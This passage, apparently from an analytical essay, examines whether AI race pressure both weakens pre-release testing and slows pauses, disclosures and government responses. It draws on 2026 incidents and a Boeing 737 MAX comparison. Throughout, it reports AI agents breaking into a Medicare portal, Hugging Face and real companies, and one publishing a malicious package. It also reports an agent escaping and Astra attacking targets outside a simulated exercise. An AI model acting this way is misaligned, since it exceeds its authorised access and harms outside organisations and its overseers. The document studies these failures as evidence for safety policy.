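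Taking every product offline would cost far more. Anthropic's total revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, and its adjusted operating margin was 11 per cent, which makes a weekly profit of about $140 million. But a shutdown would lose much more than the profit, because many of the costs would continue. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, and most of those contracts cannot be cancelled. On average, that is about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week whether or not anybody uses the chips. A week with every model offline could therefore cost nearly the full $1.3 billion, about nine times the weekly profit. (The worked example's figure of $1 billion a week turns out to be about right for a company of this size.)

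A pause in training wastes less, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or improve existing models, but the company still loses time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company that is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half the lead. The loss may also be growing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week pause loses about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have at the old rate.

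Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the news, because a major index provider was adding the company. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so attentive investors knew about it before the shares began trading.

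### Whether the delays were real

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Nobody has promised to check the 14-day rule either, although it depends on a distinction between capability research and safety research that Anthropic itself draws. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, another reader asks whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

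The prospectus is a partial answer. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement to investors can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The later announcement added alignment as a reason, but no comparable document supports that. A third reader argues that staff could also expose a sham delay. The public would still have to trust that someone knew enough and was willing to speak.

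Outside evaluators could check these claims if they had enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Whether a pause can be verified matters to rivals as well as the public. A competitor that doubts a pause has no reason to slow down in return, so only the company that pauses loses ground, and its pause does less for safety. OpenAI's pauses are open to the same doubt, though to a lesser degree. OpenAI supplied most of the dates, but Hugging Face had independently disclosed the break-in that led to the first pause.

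### How much the pauses count against the argument

These pauses show that race pressure does not always prevent developers from stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up weeks or months while a strong competitor kept releasing models, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining even though no incident forced it to.

The argument's second claim is only that competitive pressure makes developers stop later, or on stronger evidence, than they otherwise would. Testing it requires looking at how strong the evidence was and what the developer had to give up.

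| Stop | Evidence at the time | What stopped | Did customers lose a model they were using? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Clear misbehaviour in public use | An update a few days old | Only the update |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Public release | No |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | A confirmed break-in | Some training and internal work | No |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Three confirmed break-ins | Some tests and training | No |
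| OpenAI, September 2026 | A confirmed escape | Training, tests and tool use by its most capable models | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed internal tests | A planned release | No |
| Next Claude model, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining | No |

OpenAI's main pauses came after harm or a clear breach. Once a company knows that its agents have broken into another firm, its confidence that something is wrong is far above every threshold in the worked example, and it should stop even with a close rival. The pauses therefore show that pressure does not raise the threshold to certainty, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI would have acted on a 10 per cent suspicion.

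The pauses also came late. The agents had finished their attack on Hugging Face a week before OpenAI traced it to them. The first round of pauses does not seem to have fixed the underlying problem, because another agent escaped 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. In between, the company released Astra. It is hard to say whether competition shortened the first round, since OpenAI may have believed its new controls were sufficient. The delay in July was mainly a failure of monitoring, which could also have happened at a company with no rivals.

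Anthropic delayed pretraining much earlier relative to the danger, before the model existed. The delay is the best evidence in the table that a developer under pressure will sometimes act on a general worry. But postponing a training run is also one of the least disruptive ways to stop, because customers don't notice, no contracts are broken, and the company can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the period when it had originally planned to be pretraining their successor.

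OpenAI's September pause is harder to classify. If "tool use" included the agents its own staff rely on, then OpenAI halted a good deal of internal deployment, which would be a deployment correction and probably an expensive one. Most press reports treated the announcement as a pause in training.

The table contains no case in which a developer withdrew an established, profitable model on uncertain evidence while a rival was close behind. Race pressure should matter most in that situation. But the table may lack such a case simply because no model has yet given its developer enough reason to withdraw it.

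Astra comes closest to a test of whether competitive pressure makes developers hesitate to withdraw a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which had no paying customers yet, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. On the day that news came out, AISI published its finding that the original Astra had attacked targets outside a simulated exercise in about one run in eight. OpenAI kept Astra on the market, although the two faults sound similar.

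This comparison may mislead because AISI had switched off safeguards that protect the public version, Astra may have suspected that the exercise was not real, and GPT-6.1 may have behaved much worse in tests that OpenAI has not published. An unreleased model is also easier to hold back regardless of competition, because no customer depends on it. Separating the effect of competition from that of customer dependence would require evidence of how OpenAI treated the same fault in a deployed model when no competitor was near.

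## Why incidents are disclosed late and governments hesitate to intervene

A developer reluctant to withdraw a suspect model can still warn others about it. Customers could then stop relying on the model, other developers could look for the same fault in their own models, and a government could order a restriction the developer would not adopt voluntarily. So q also depends on how quickly others learn of the problem.

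### What a developer loses and gains by disclosing

Customers who learn that a model has misbehaved may move to a rival, even if the rival's model has the same fault and the rival has not disclosed it. Investors may become more cautious, and officials may ask questions. Axios reported in September 2026 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

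A detailed account can also help competitors. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation of how one of its models got into an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI described the kind of research questions it uses to train models to find and analyse information. That description reveals little about the company's tools and methods, but a full account of how an agent escaped would probably reveal more.

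Rivals can gain more from a disclosure than the company that makes it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, and it received bad publicity. The announcement served as a useful warning to Anthropic, which began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days later and found three break-ins it had missed.

Disclosure also has commercial benefits. A company that reports its own mistake can explain it before a journalist does, and a reputation for candour may attract customers. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) calls the remark an apparent dig at a rival.

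The main reason to disclose may be that the fault is likely to come out anyway. The earlier worked example can show how a close rival affects this choice. Suppose that disclosing a fault costs the developer $1 billion in legal bills and lost goodwill, and forces it to take the model offline for two weeks. If it keeps quiet and somebody else exposes the fault, it has to make the same stop and loses $20 billion in fines and lost trust. It then gains by disclosing if the chance of exposure is greater than

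(1 + cost of the stop) / (20 + cost of the stop)

A two-week stop costs $2 billion if all the rivals stop too, $4 billion with a distant rival and $17 billion with a close one. The developer should therefore disclose if it sees more than a 14, 21 or 49 per cent chance of exposure, respectively. (Harm done by the model in the meantime would lower all three figures.)

If the fault can be reported without taking anything offline, the figure is 5 per cent regardless of who the rivals are. A close rival might win more of the developer's customers after a disclosure, but it would also win more after an exposure, so the effect on the decision is unclear. Race pressure should therefore delay disclosure most when the fault is in a product that earns a lot of money. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests or training, and the developers could report them without withdrawing anything from customers.

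### Three timelines

In the first case, in June, an experimental internal OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria, Australia. It could not find the answer, so it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

The other two cases happened during hacking exercises run by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. In these exercises, a model searches other machines in a simulated network for a hidden piece of data. Somebody had left the internet connection on by mistake, and models from Anthropic and Google broke into real companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software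 package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, Irregular's tests | Google, Irregular's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | From April | May |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | 24 July | End of July |
| Affected organisations learned | 10 September | 27 July, except one that Anthropic had not reached | Date not public |
| Government learned | 10 September (the agency), 19 September (the prime minister's office) | Unclear | Date not public |
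| Public learned | By 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |

The OpenAI dates are Australian, and most come from documents the government gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order. The dates for Anthropic come from the company itself, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. Google confirmed its incident only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

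*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's claim that it told OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in late July that their models had broken out in its tests. Anthropic says it found its three cases itself and then told Irregular. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic's call led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. In that case, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face indirectly alerted Google as well.

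The four companies disclosed the same mistake separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. By then Irregular could say that Google's case matched earlier ones and was not a new problem, so waiting may have made Google's admission less embarrassing. If all four had published together, none would have lost much ground to the others.

### Late detection and late disclosure

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI knew anything. The break-in went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) arrives at 84 days instead of 83 because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.)

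Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before detection. It took at least 85 days to notice the earliest break-in, but only three more to contact the companies it could reach and another three to tell the public. Google took two to three months to find out and then seven weeks to disclose it publicly.

According to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, none of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had detected the activity. How long detection took therefore depended almost entirely on the developers' own monitoring, which was poor. OpenAI says its current systems would have spotted the Medicare break-in and paged staff at once. Anthropic admits it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts.

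The sources do not show that competition contributed to weak monitoring, though it may have, since engineers building better models are not available to read logs. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the test machines were online, which could also have happened at a company with no rivals.

Late disclosure is better evidence for the argument about race pressure, because the developer already knows about the problem and is choosing whom to tell. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some of that time was probably necessary, since OpenAI had found the incident during a review of billions of training and test runs. But the checking did not produce an accurate report. OpenAI wrote in the email of 10 September that it had no evidence that the model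 had accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

OpenAI could also have sent a short warning first and the details later. Anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have exploited it until the agency took the site down on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI recorded the incident. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

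Google gave a different reason, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It saw no need for public disclosure because its model had caused no harm. Google said the model stopped each time it recognised a real company, and the company did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Google also said it had notified the three companies and the federal authorities.

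That policy is defensible for an ordinary security flaw that somebody has already fixed. It works less well for AI, because other developers and users need to know how models behave as well as which password was weak. A model that breaks in and then stops is better than one that carries on, but the break-in still happened. If developers report only cases that caused damage, outsiders will learn nothing from near misses, which are probably far more common.

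Neither the companies nor the press accounts of these three cases attribute any of the delays to competition. A company is unlikely to volunteer that reason, so its absence from an apology is only weak evidence that competition played no part. The evidence from the dates is mixed.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after recording the Medicare incident but before reporting it. News that another OpenAI model had broken into a government service would have been unwelcome in the weeks before that launch. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the government had not yet been formally told of the breach. The timing of the launch and the meeting is consistent with OpenAI putting off bad news. It is also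 consistent with a security team working through a long list of incidents and not having told OpenAI's executives about this one.

The comparison with Anthropic counts against competition as the main explanation. The two companies are close rivals and presumably feel similar pressure, yet OpenAI took at least 29 days to contact the affected organisation, while Anthropic took three. Anthropic's decision was easier, because OpenAI had already admitted something worse. OpenAI moved much faster in July, when it announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. In the earlier formula, the chance of exposure was close to 100 per cent in July but much lower in August, when the Australian agency had noticed nothing.

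These three cases also don't include any incident that a developer has kept quiet. OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, and more cases may appear. If competition leads companies to hide incidents, the longest delays are the least likely to appear in a table like this.

### What the Australian government did with the report

OpenAI emailed its report to a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and, according to Information Age, found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

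The agency rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office learned of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. The country's AI Safety Institute also learned of it only then, because the agency's staff had been concentrating on checking and repairing their own systems. That was sensible for a software fault, but it did not address whether the same model was still running and might be breaking in somewhere else, which matters more if the cause is a misaligned model.

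Officials also had a reason to keep the matter private. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just published six other incidents and asked whether this one would be next. The agency's head of security replied by text that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so publicity could no longer have helped attackers get in through it. The minister's written briefing highlighted the likely media interest.

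Australia has no developer that competes with OpenAI or Google, so fear of losing an AI race cannot explain why the news moved slowly between its offices. The agency was using a procedure designed for ordinary software faults, which could cause a much longer delay in an emergency. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said that attackers now exploit a new weakness about ten hours after someone detects it, down from two and a half years.

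### When the government is racing too

Once a government understands a report, it should in principle be more willing than the developer to stop a model. The developer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the $900 billion of harm that a misaligned model would cause, while a government should care about most or all of it. A government can also make every domestic company stop at once, so it only has to worry about foreign rivals.

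Suppose a government faces a close foreign rival and, like the developer, has a 15 per cent chance each week of losing the lead and values that lead at $50 billion. It should then order a two-week stop if it thinks the chance that the model is misaligned is above 1.9 per cent, whereas the developer would wait for 18.9 per cent. But a government may believe that military power and decades of economic growth depend on the lead. If it values the lead at $500 billion, its threshold rises to 16.9 per cent, which makes it only slightly more willing to act than the developer.

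The same reasoning applies to milder restrictions, since each one that slows domestic developers gives a foreign rival some time to catch up.

The United States fits this description best. In July 2025 the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, Axios reported that President Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September, the day after his government announced a new AI dialogue with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

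By the time of these remarks, Altman had agreed with Amodei that developers should slow down. The heads of two leading companies were therefore asking for a common delay, in which neither would have lost much ground to the other. That month, the federal government was less willing to slow down than some of the companies were. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor but cannot be enforced in court.

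However, none of the quoted remarks mentions China, and an administration that disliked regulation in general might have made them even without a foreign rival. Trump may also doubt that the danger is serious. The title of the 2025 plan shows that the government sees itself as racing, but it doesn't show that the government would have restricted AI more if there were no race.

### The European postponement

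The European Union has also delayed restrictions, though for different stated reasons. Under its AI Act, developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, were to take on new duties from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

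When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and that some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. This explanation has nothing to do with a race, since a rule whose standards did not exist would be hard to enforce even with no foreign competitors. The wider package was also meant to reduce paperwork and make European businesses more competitive. That aim is closer to race pressure, but it covers the costs of all kinds of companies and not just the speed of AI development.

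The postponement is also fairly weak evidence of how Europe would respond to a misaligned frontier model. The high-risk duties apply mainly to particular uses of AI, while the most capable general-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act that has applied since August 2025. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery. The delay therefore does not prove that competition has disabled European regulators.

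### What governments did do

Besides Hawley's Senate inquiry, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the president promised never to stifle AI. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

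Australia went further. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly and set up a task force, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 October. On 10 November, less than seven weeks after the public learned of the breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the government's plan for a safety regulator that could impose large penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the plan does not yet oblige anyone to report an incident. The legislation is not due until 2027.

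These actions show that competition does not always stop governments from responding. But an inquiry barely slows a country in a race, because developers can keep training and selling models while their lawyers answer questions. Officials did not order any company to restrict or withdraw a model in these cases. Governments, like the developers that paused training but kept their products on sale, mostly chose responses that would cause little delay.

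There may have been no good reason to do more. The Medicare model was not on sale, the direct damage was small, and OpenAI had already paused the relevant kind of training for its most capable models. Australia also had little power over a model running inside an American company. We can learn more from the 2026 cases about how governments investigate than about whether they would shut down a popular model on uncertain evidence.

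### Other reasons for hesitation

One objection to the argument about state competition is that governments are often slow to regulate new technology, whether or not they are racing anyone. Officials may lack expertise, companies may lobby them, and they may doubt that the risk is large. Australia is evidence for this objection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation, saying the country had "no federal oversight of AI models". Other experts wanted more staff and money for Australia's two new AI agencies. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

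Doubt about the risk mattered too. Albanese called the incident unacceptable but said its direct implications were minor. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government also wanted American companies to invest in Australia and train their models there, partly because it expected this to give it more influence over them. Seeking this investment is a kind of competition between states, but Australia has no lead in AI to lose. Its worry would be that a strict rule sends a data centre to another country.

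Lobbying is harder to separate from race pressure, because a foreign rival makes a lobbyist's case stronger. But not all the companies lobbied against rules. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. A company that fears losing customers if it reports a break-in has good reason to want its rivals to report theirs too. Such a law is also easy to support while apologising for a breach, before anyone has written the details.

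Late disclosure makes all of these problems worse. Officials who hear about few incidents get little practice handling them and have less reason to believe the next one could be serious. A government may therefore sincerely doubt that an incident is serious, partly because developers have not told it about earlier ones.

The role of competition between states would be easier to judge if one government had to deal with the same fault in a domestic model and a foreign one. Its expertise and general doubts about AI risk would be the same in both cases, but fear of losing the lead in AI should make it more lenient with the domestic model. Ordinary protectionism would have a similar effect, so leniency alone would not show that this fear was the cause.

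Lack of expertise and fear of a rival also affect the probability of catastrophe differently. If officials everywhere lack expertise, q is higher at every level of race pressure, which raises the risk but does not by itself make p and q rise together. Competition between states adds to the covariance of p and q only if governments hold back more where and when developers are also rushing.

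## How strongly the two effects are coupled

Nobody has measured whether developers who rush their testing also tend to respond badly. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that race pressure can affect both testing and response. But the dependence multiplier, which corrects the product of the average p and the average q, depends on how much both p and q change when the pressure changes.

### What would have to be measured

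A researcher would need to know how much p rises with R, how much q rises with R, and how much R differs between developers or over time. Suppose R follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation of extra pressure multiplies p by a factor A and q by a factor B. As long as p and q stay small,

dependence multiplier = exp(ln A × ln B)

The multiplier is 1.18 if the extra pressure raises both p and q by half, 1.6 if it doubles both, and 3.3 if it triples both. If the pressure has no effect on q, B is 1 and the multiplier is also 1, however much the pressure damages testing.

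Measuring A and B directly would take too many cases to be feasible. In the earlier two-level illustration, p is 2 per cent under low pressure and 10 per cent under high pressure. By the standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 140 releases at each level for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The other probability, q, is 5 per cent under low pressure and 30 per cent under high pressure. An equal chance of detecting that difference would require about 35 misaligned deployments at each level. Only one low-pressure release in 50 is misaligned, so collecting 35 would take about 1,750 low-pressure releases. About 12 of the 70 misaligned deployments across both levels would end in catastrophe.

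Researchers therefore have to use substitutes. For p, they could count the serious faults that outsiders find after release. For q, they could measure the time between the first internal warning and a restriction on the model, the time before affected organisations hear about a fault, or the results of unannounced shutdown drills. A developer might do well on all of these measures when faults are small and still hesitate over a large one. The best design would follow the same developers for years and compare periods when a rival was close with periods when none was, because much else about each developer would stay the same.

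### Why the AI record cannot supply it

The public record contains a handful of incidents, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all within about a year and a half. None was a catastrophe, so anyone estimating q has to infer it from delays and near misses.

There is also no agreed measure of competitive pressure. One could use the gap between rivals' launch dates, a developer's lead on benchmarks, or the share of customers who switch each month. These measures can conflict, since a company may have the best model and still be losing customers. Its decisions depend on how much its executives expect to lose by waiting, which they rarely publish. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately do not score how likely or how detectable the failure modes they describe are. They analyze prevention and recovery separately but warn that the two may still have common causes, because the same institutions can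 support both.

If pressure also discourages developers from disclosing incidents, the public record will make the coupling look weaker than it is. In the illustration, 10 of every 1,000 deployments are misaligned under low pressure and 50 under high pressure. If developers disclose 80 per cent of these cases under low pressure but only 20 per cent under high pressure, outsiders will hear of eight and ten cases respectively. They would conclude that high pressure makes misaligned deployment 1.25 times as likely, when it makes it five times as likely.

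### The Boeing 737 MAX before certification

Older industries are better documented. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people, one commercial pressure seems to have affected both steps. The main source here is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a prosecutorial tone, but it quotes internal emails and interviews at length and draws on the official accident investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

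Boeing built the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new airliner from its main rival, Airbus. By one industry analyst's estimate, developing a new aircraft in 2011 would have cost roughly $10 billion, while putting new engines on the existing 737 would have cost about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines, which were larger and sat differently on the aircraft, making it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

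Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the plane cheaper for airlines to adopt. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

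MCAS threatened that plan. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about the test. In June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign.

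Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told investigators that one of its mantras was "the value of a day", which is close to what R measures. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one category of electronics testing to save money, but a company without a rival might have made the same cut. The attempts to avoid simulator training are easier to connect with competition, because Boeing was using cheap training to sell the plane.

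### The decision to keep flying

On 29 October 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Within days, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots advice that did not name MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

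In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Boeing officials had told American Airlines pilots in late November that the fix might take about six weeks. A short wait can make such a decision look tolerable. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over thirty years, the chance of one in any six weeks would be about 6 per cent. But the fix was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane, and the FAA followed on 13 March, about three months after its estimate.

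Boeing continued to resist training after the first crash. On 30 January 2019 it told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and it asked the agency to require only that pilots read printed material about the software. This is the best evidence for a common cause in the Boeing case, because the company had kept MCAS out of view before certification to protect a selling point and was still protecting it when pilots most needed to know about the software.

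It is less clear that competition explains the FAA's decision. The agency had no rival, and it said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify a grounding. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee instead blames the FAA for becoming too close to Boeing. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and 39 per cent of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they felt undue pressure. Competition may have influenced the FAA through these employees, because Boeing was in a hurry, but an agency that depended so heavily on Boeing might have deferred to it even if Boeing had had no competitors.

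Some of the failures had nothing to do with competition. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault on another flight. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut the power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain then left the switches out of his maintenance log entry, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

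### Where the comparison with AI fails

The case shows that one pressure can affect both steps, but it cannot show how strong the coupling usually is. The committee investigated the MAX because it had crashed twice. A disaster requires failures of both prevention and response, so a researcher who studied only disasters would find both failures every time, even if the two were independent. To measure the coupling, the researcher would also need to study aircraft that manufacturers rushed and then withdrew after the first warning, but those cases are rarely documented in as much detail as the committee's 245-page report.

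MCAS was badly designed but not misaligned. It followed its program while acting on a false reading, and it could not recognise a test, hide what it was doing or copy itself to another aircraft. Grounding the aircraft therefore ended the danger, even though the order came late. A similar delay with a misaligned AI system could be much worse if the system left the developer's control during it.

Crashes are also impossible to overlook, whereas some AI developers took almost three months to notice that their models had broken into other organisations. The FAA already had the legal power to ground every MAX in the United States, but most governments have no such power over AI models. For these reasons, a weak response may be more likely with AI than it was with the MAX.

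On the other hand, an AI developer can often stop more cheaply, and race pressure has less influence on the decision when stopping costs less. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to its previous version in about 24 hours, but an airline cannot replace a fleet that quickly. AI developers that have kept the weights can also change a faulty model without recalling it from hundreds of separate owners.

### The AI cases on both steps

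The table compares the main AI cases from the earlier sections. "Weak" describes what happened and does not imply that competition caused it.

| Case | Prevention | Response | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weak | Strong: rollback within days | Opposite |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, June 2026 | Weak | Weak: slow to detect and to disclose | Both weak |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July 2026 | Weak | Mixed: slow to detect, then quick to disclose | Mixed |
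| Anthropic, Irregular's tests, 2026 | Weak | Mixed: slow to detect, then quick to disclose | Mixed |
| Google, Irregular's test, 2026 | Weak | Weak: slow to detect and to tell the public | Both weak |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Uncertain: short outside tests of alignment | Uncertain: stayed on sale after AISI's findings | Possibly both weak |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Strong: delayed public release | Not tested | Unknown |

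This table cannot yield a correlation, because prevention was weak in all five cases where the response is clear enough to judge. Most of the cases became public only because something had gone wrong, which is the same selection problem as with the MAX. A proper comparison would also need releases that a developer did not rush, and evidence of how that developer later handled problems with them.

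The three OpenAI incidents followed three different patterns within fifteen months. The visibility of each fault explains these patterns fairly well, since only the Medicare break-in was unknown outside OpenAI. Race pressure might also have differed between the three dates, though no published measure would confirm it.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The effects of growing capability and race pressure are hardest to separate in comparisons over time. Models became much more capable between early 2025 and late 2026, and competition between developers probably intensified too, so either change could explain a rise in both p and q over that period. It would help to compare, on a single date, developers with equally capable models but different leads.

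Correcting for capability can also remove part of the effect of competition, because competition is one reason capability grows. Similarly, Boeing chose larger engines for the 737 MAX as a cheap way to compete with Airbus, and those engines made the aircraft harder to control. A researcher who treated the engines as a separate technical cause would miss part of the effect of competition.

Company culture could make a developer careless at both steps with or without a rival. Many observers date Boeing's decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, long before Airbus's A320neo. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas, said in 2004 that he had intended Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019, the company spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, money it could have spent on testing.

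But Boeing gave the 787 Dreamliner a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. When an engineer proposed the same feature for the MAX in 2013, managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The culture was presumably similar in both programmes, so the particular demands on the MAX seem to have mattered too. Culture does not fully explain the AI cases either, since OpenAI responded quickly to one incident and slowly to another. But it may partly explain why Anthropic warned the affected organisations so much sooner than OpenAI did.

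Poor evaluation can also weaken the response directly. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee reports that, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA did not have a complete picture of MCAS until it began an internal review in January 2019, after the first crash. Boeing had not analysed what a false sensor reading would do in combination with other failures. It had also known since August 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and it planned to fix the alert in 2020. These gaps would have weakened the response of pilots and regulators even if nobody had been worried about competition from Airbus.

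One way to tell ignorance from unwillingness is to look at what people did once they had the information. By mid-December 2018 the FAA had its estimate of 15 further crashes, and Boeing had briefed it on the missing analyses. The FAA still left the plane in service for another three months. Ignorance can therefore explain the November response better than the January one. Even then, the knowledge was unevenly spread. The FAA's head of aviation safety told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

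A drill could make the same separation for AI developers. An outside team could give the staff on duty a full and accurate account of a simulated fault and record how long they take to restrict the model. If staff at companies with close rivals still take longer, missing information does not explain the delay.

### Reasons to expect weak or negative coupling

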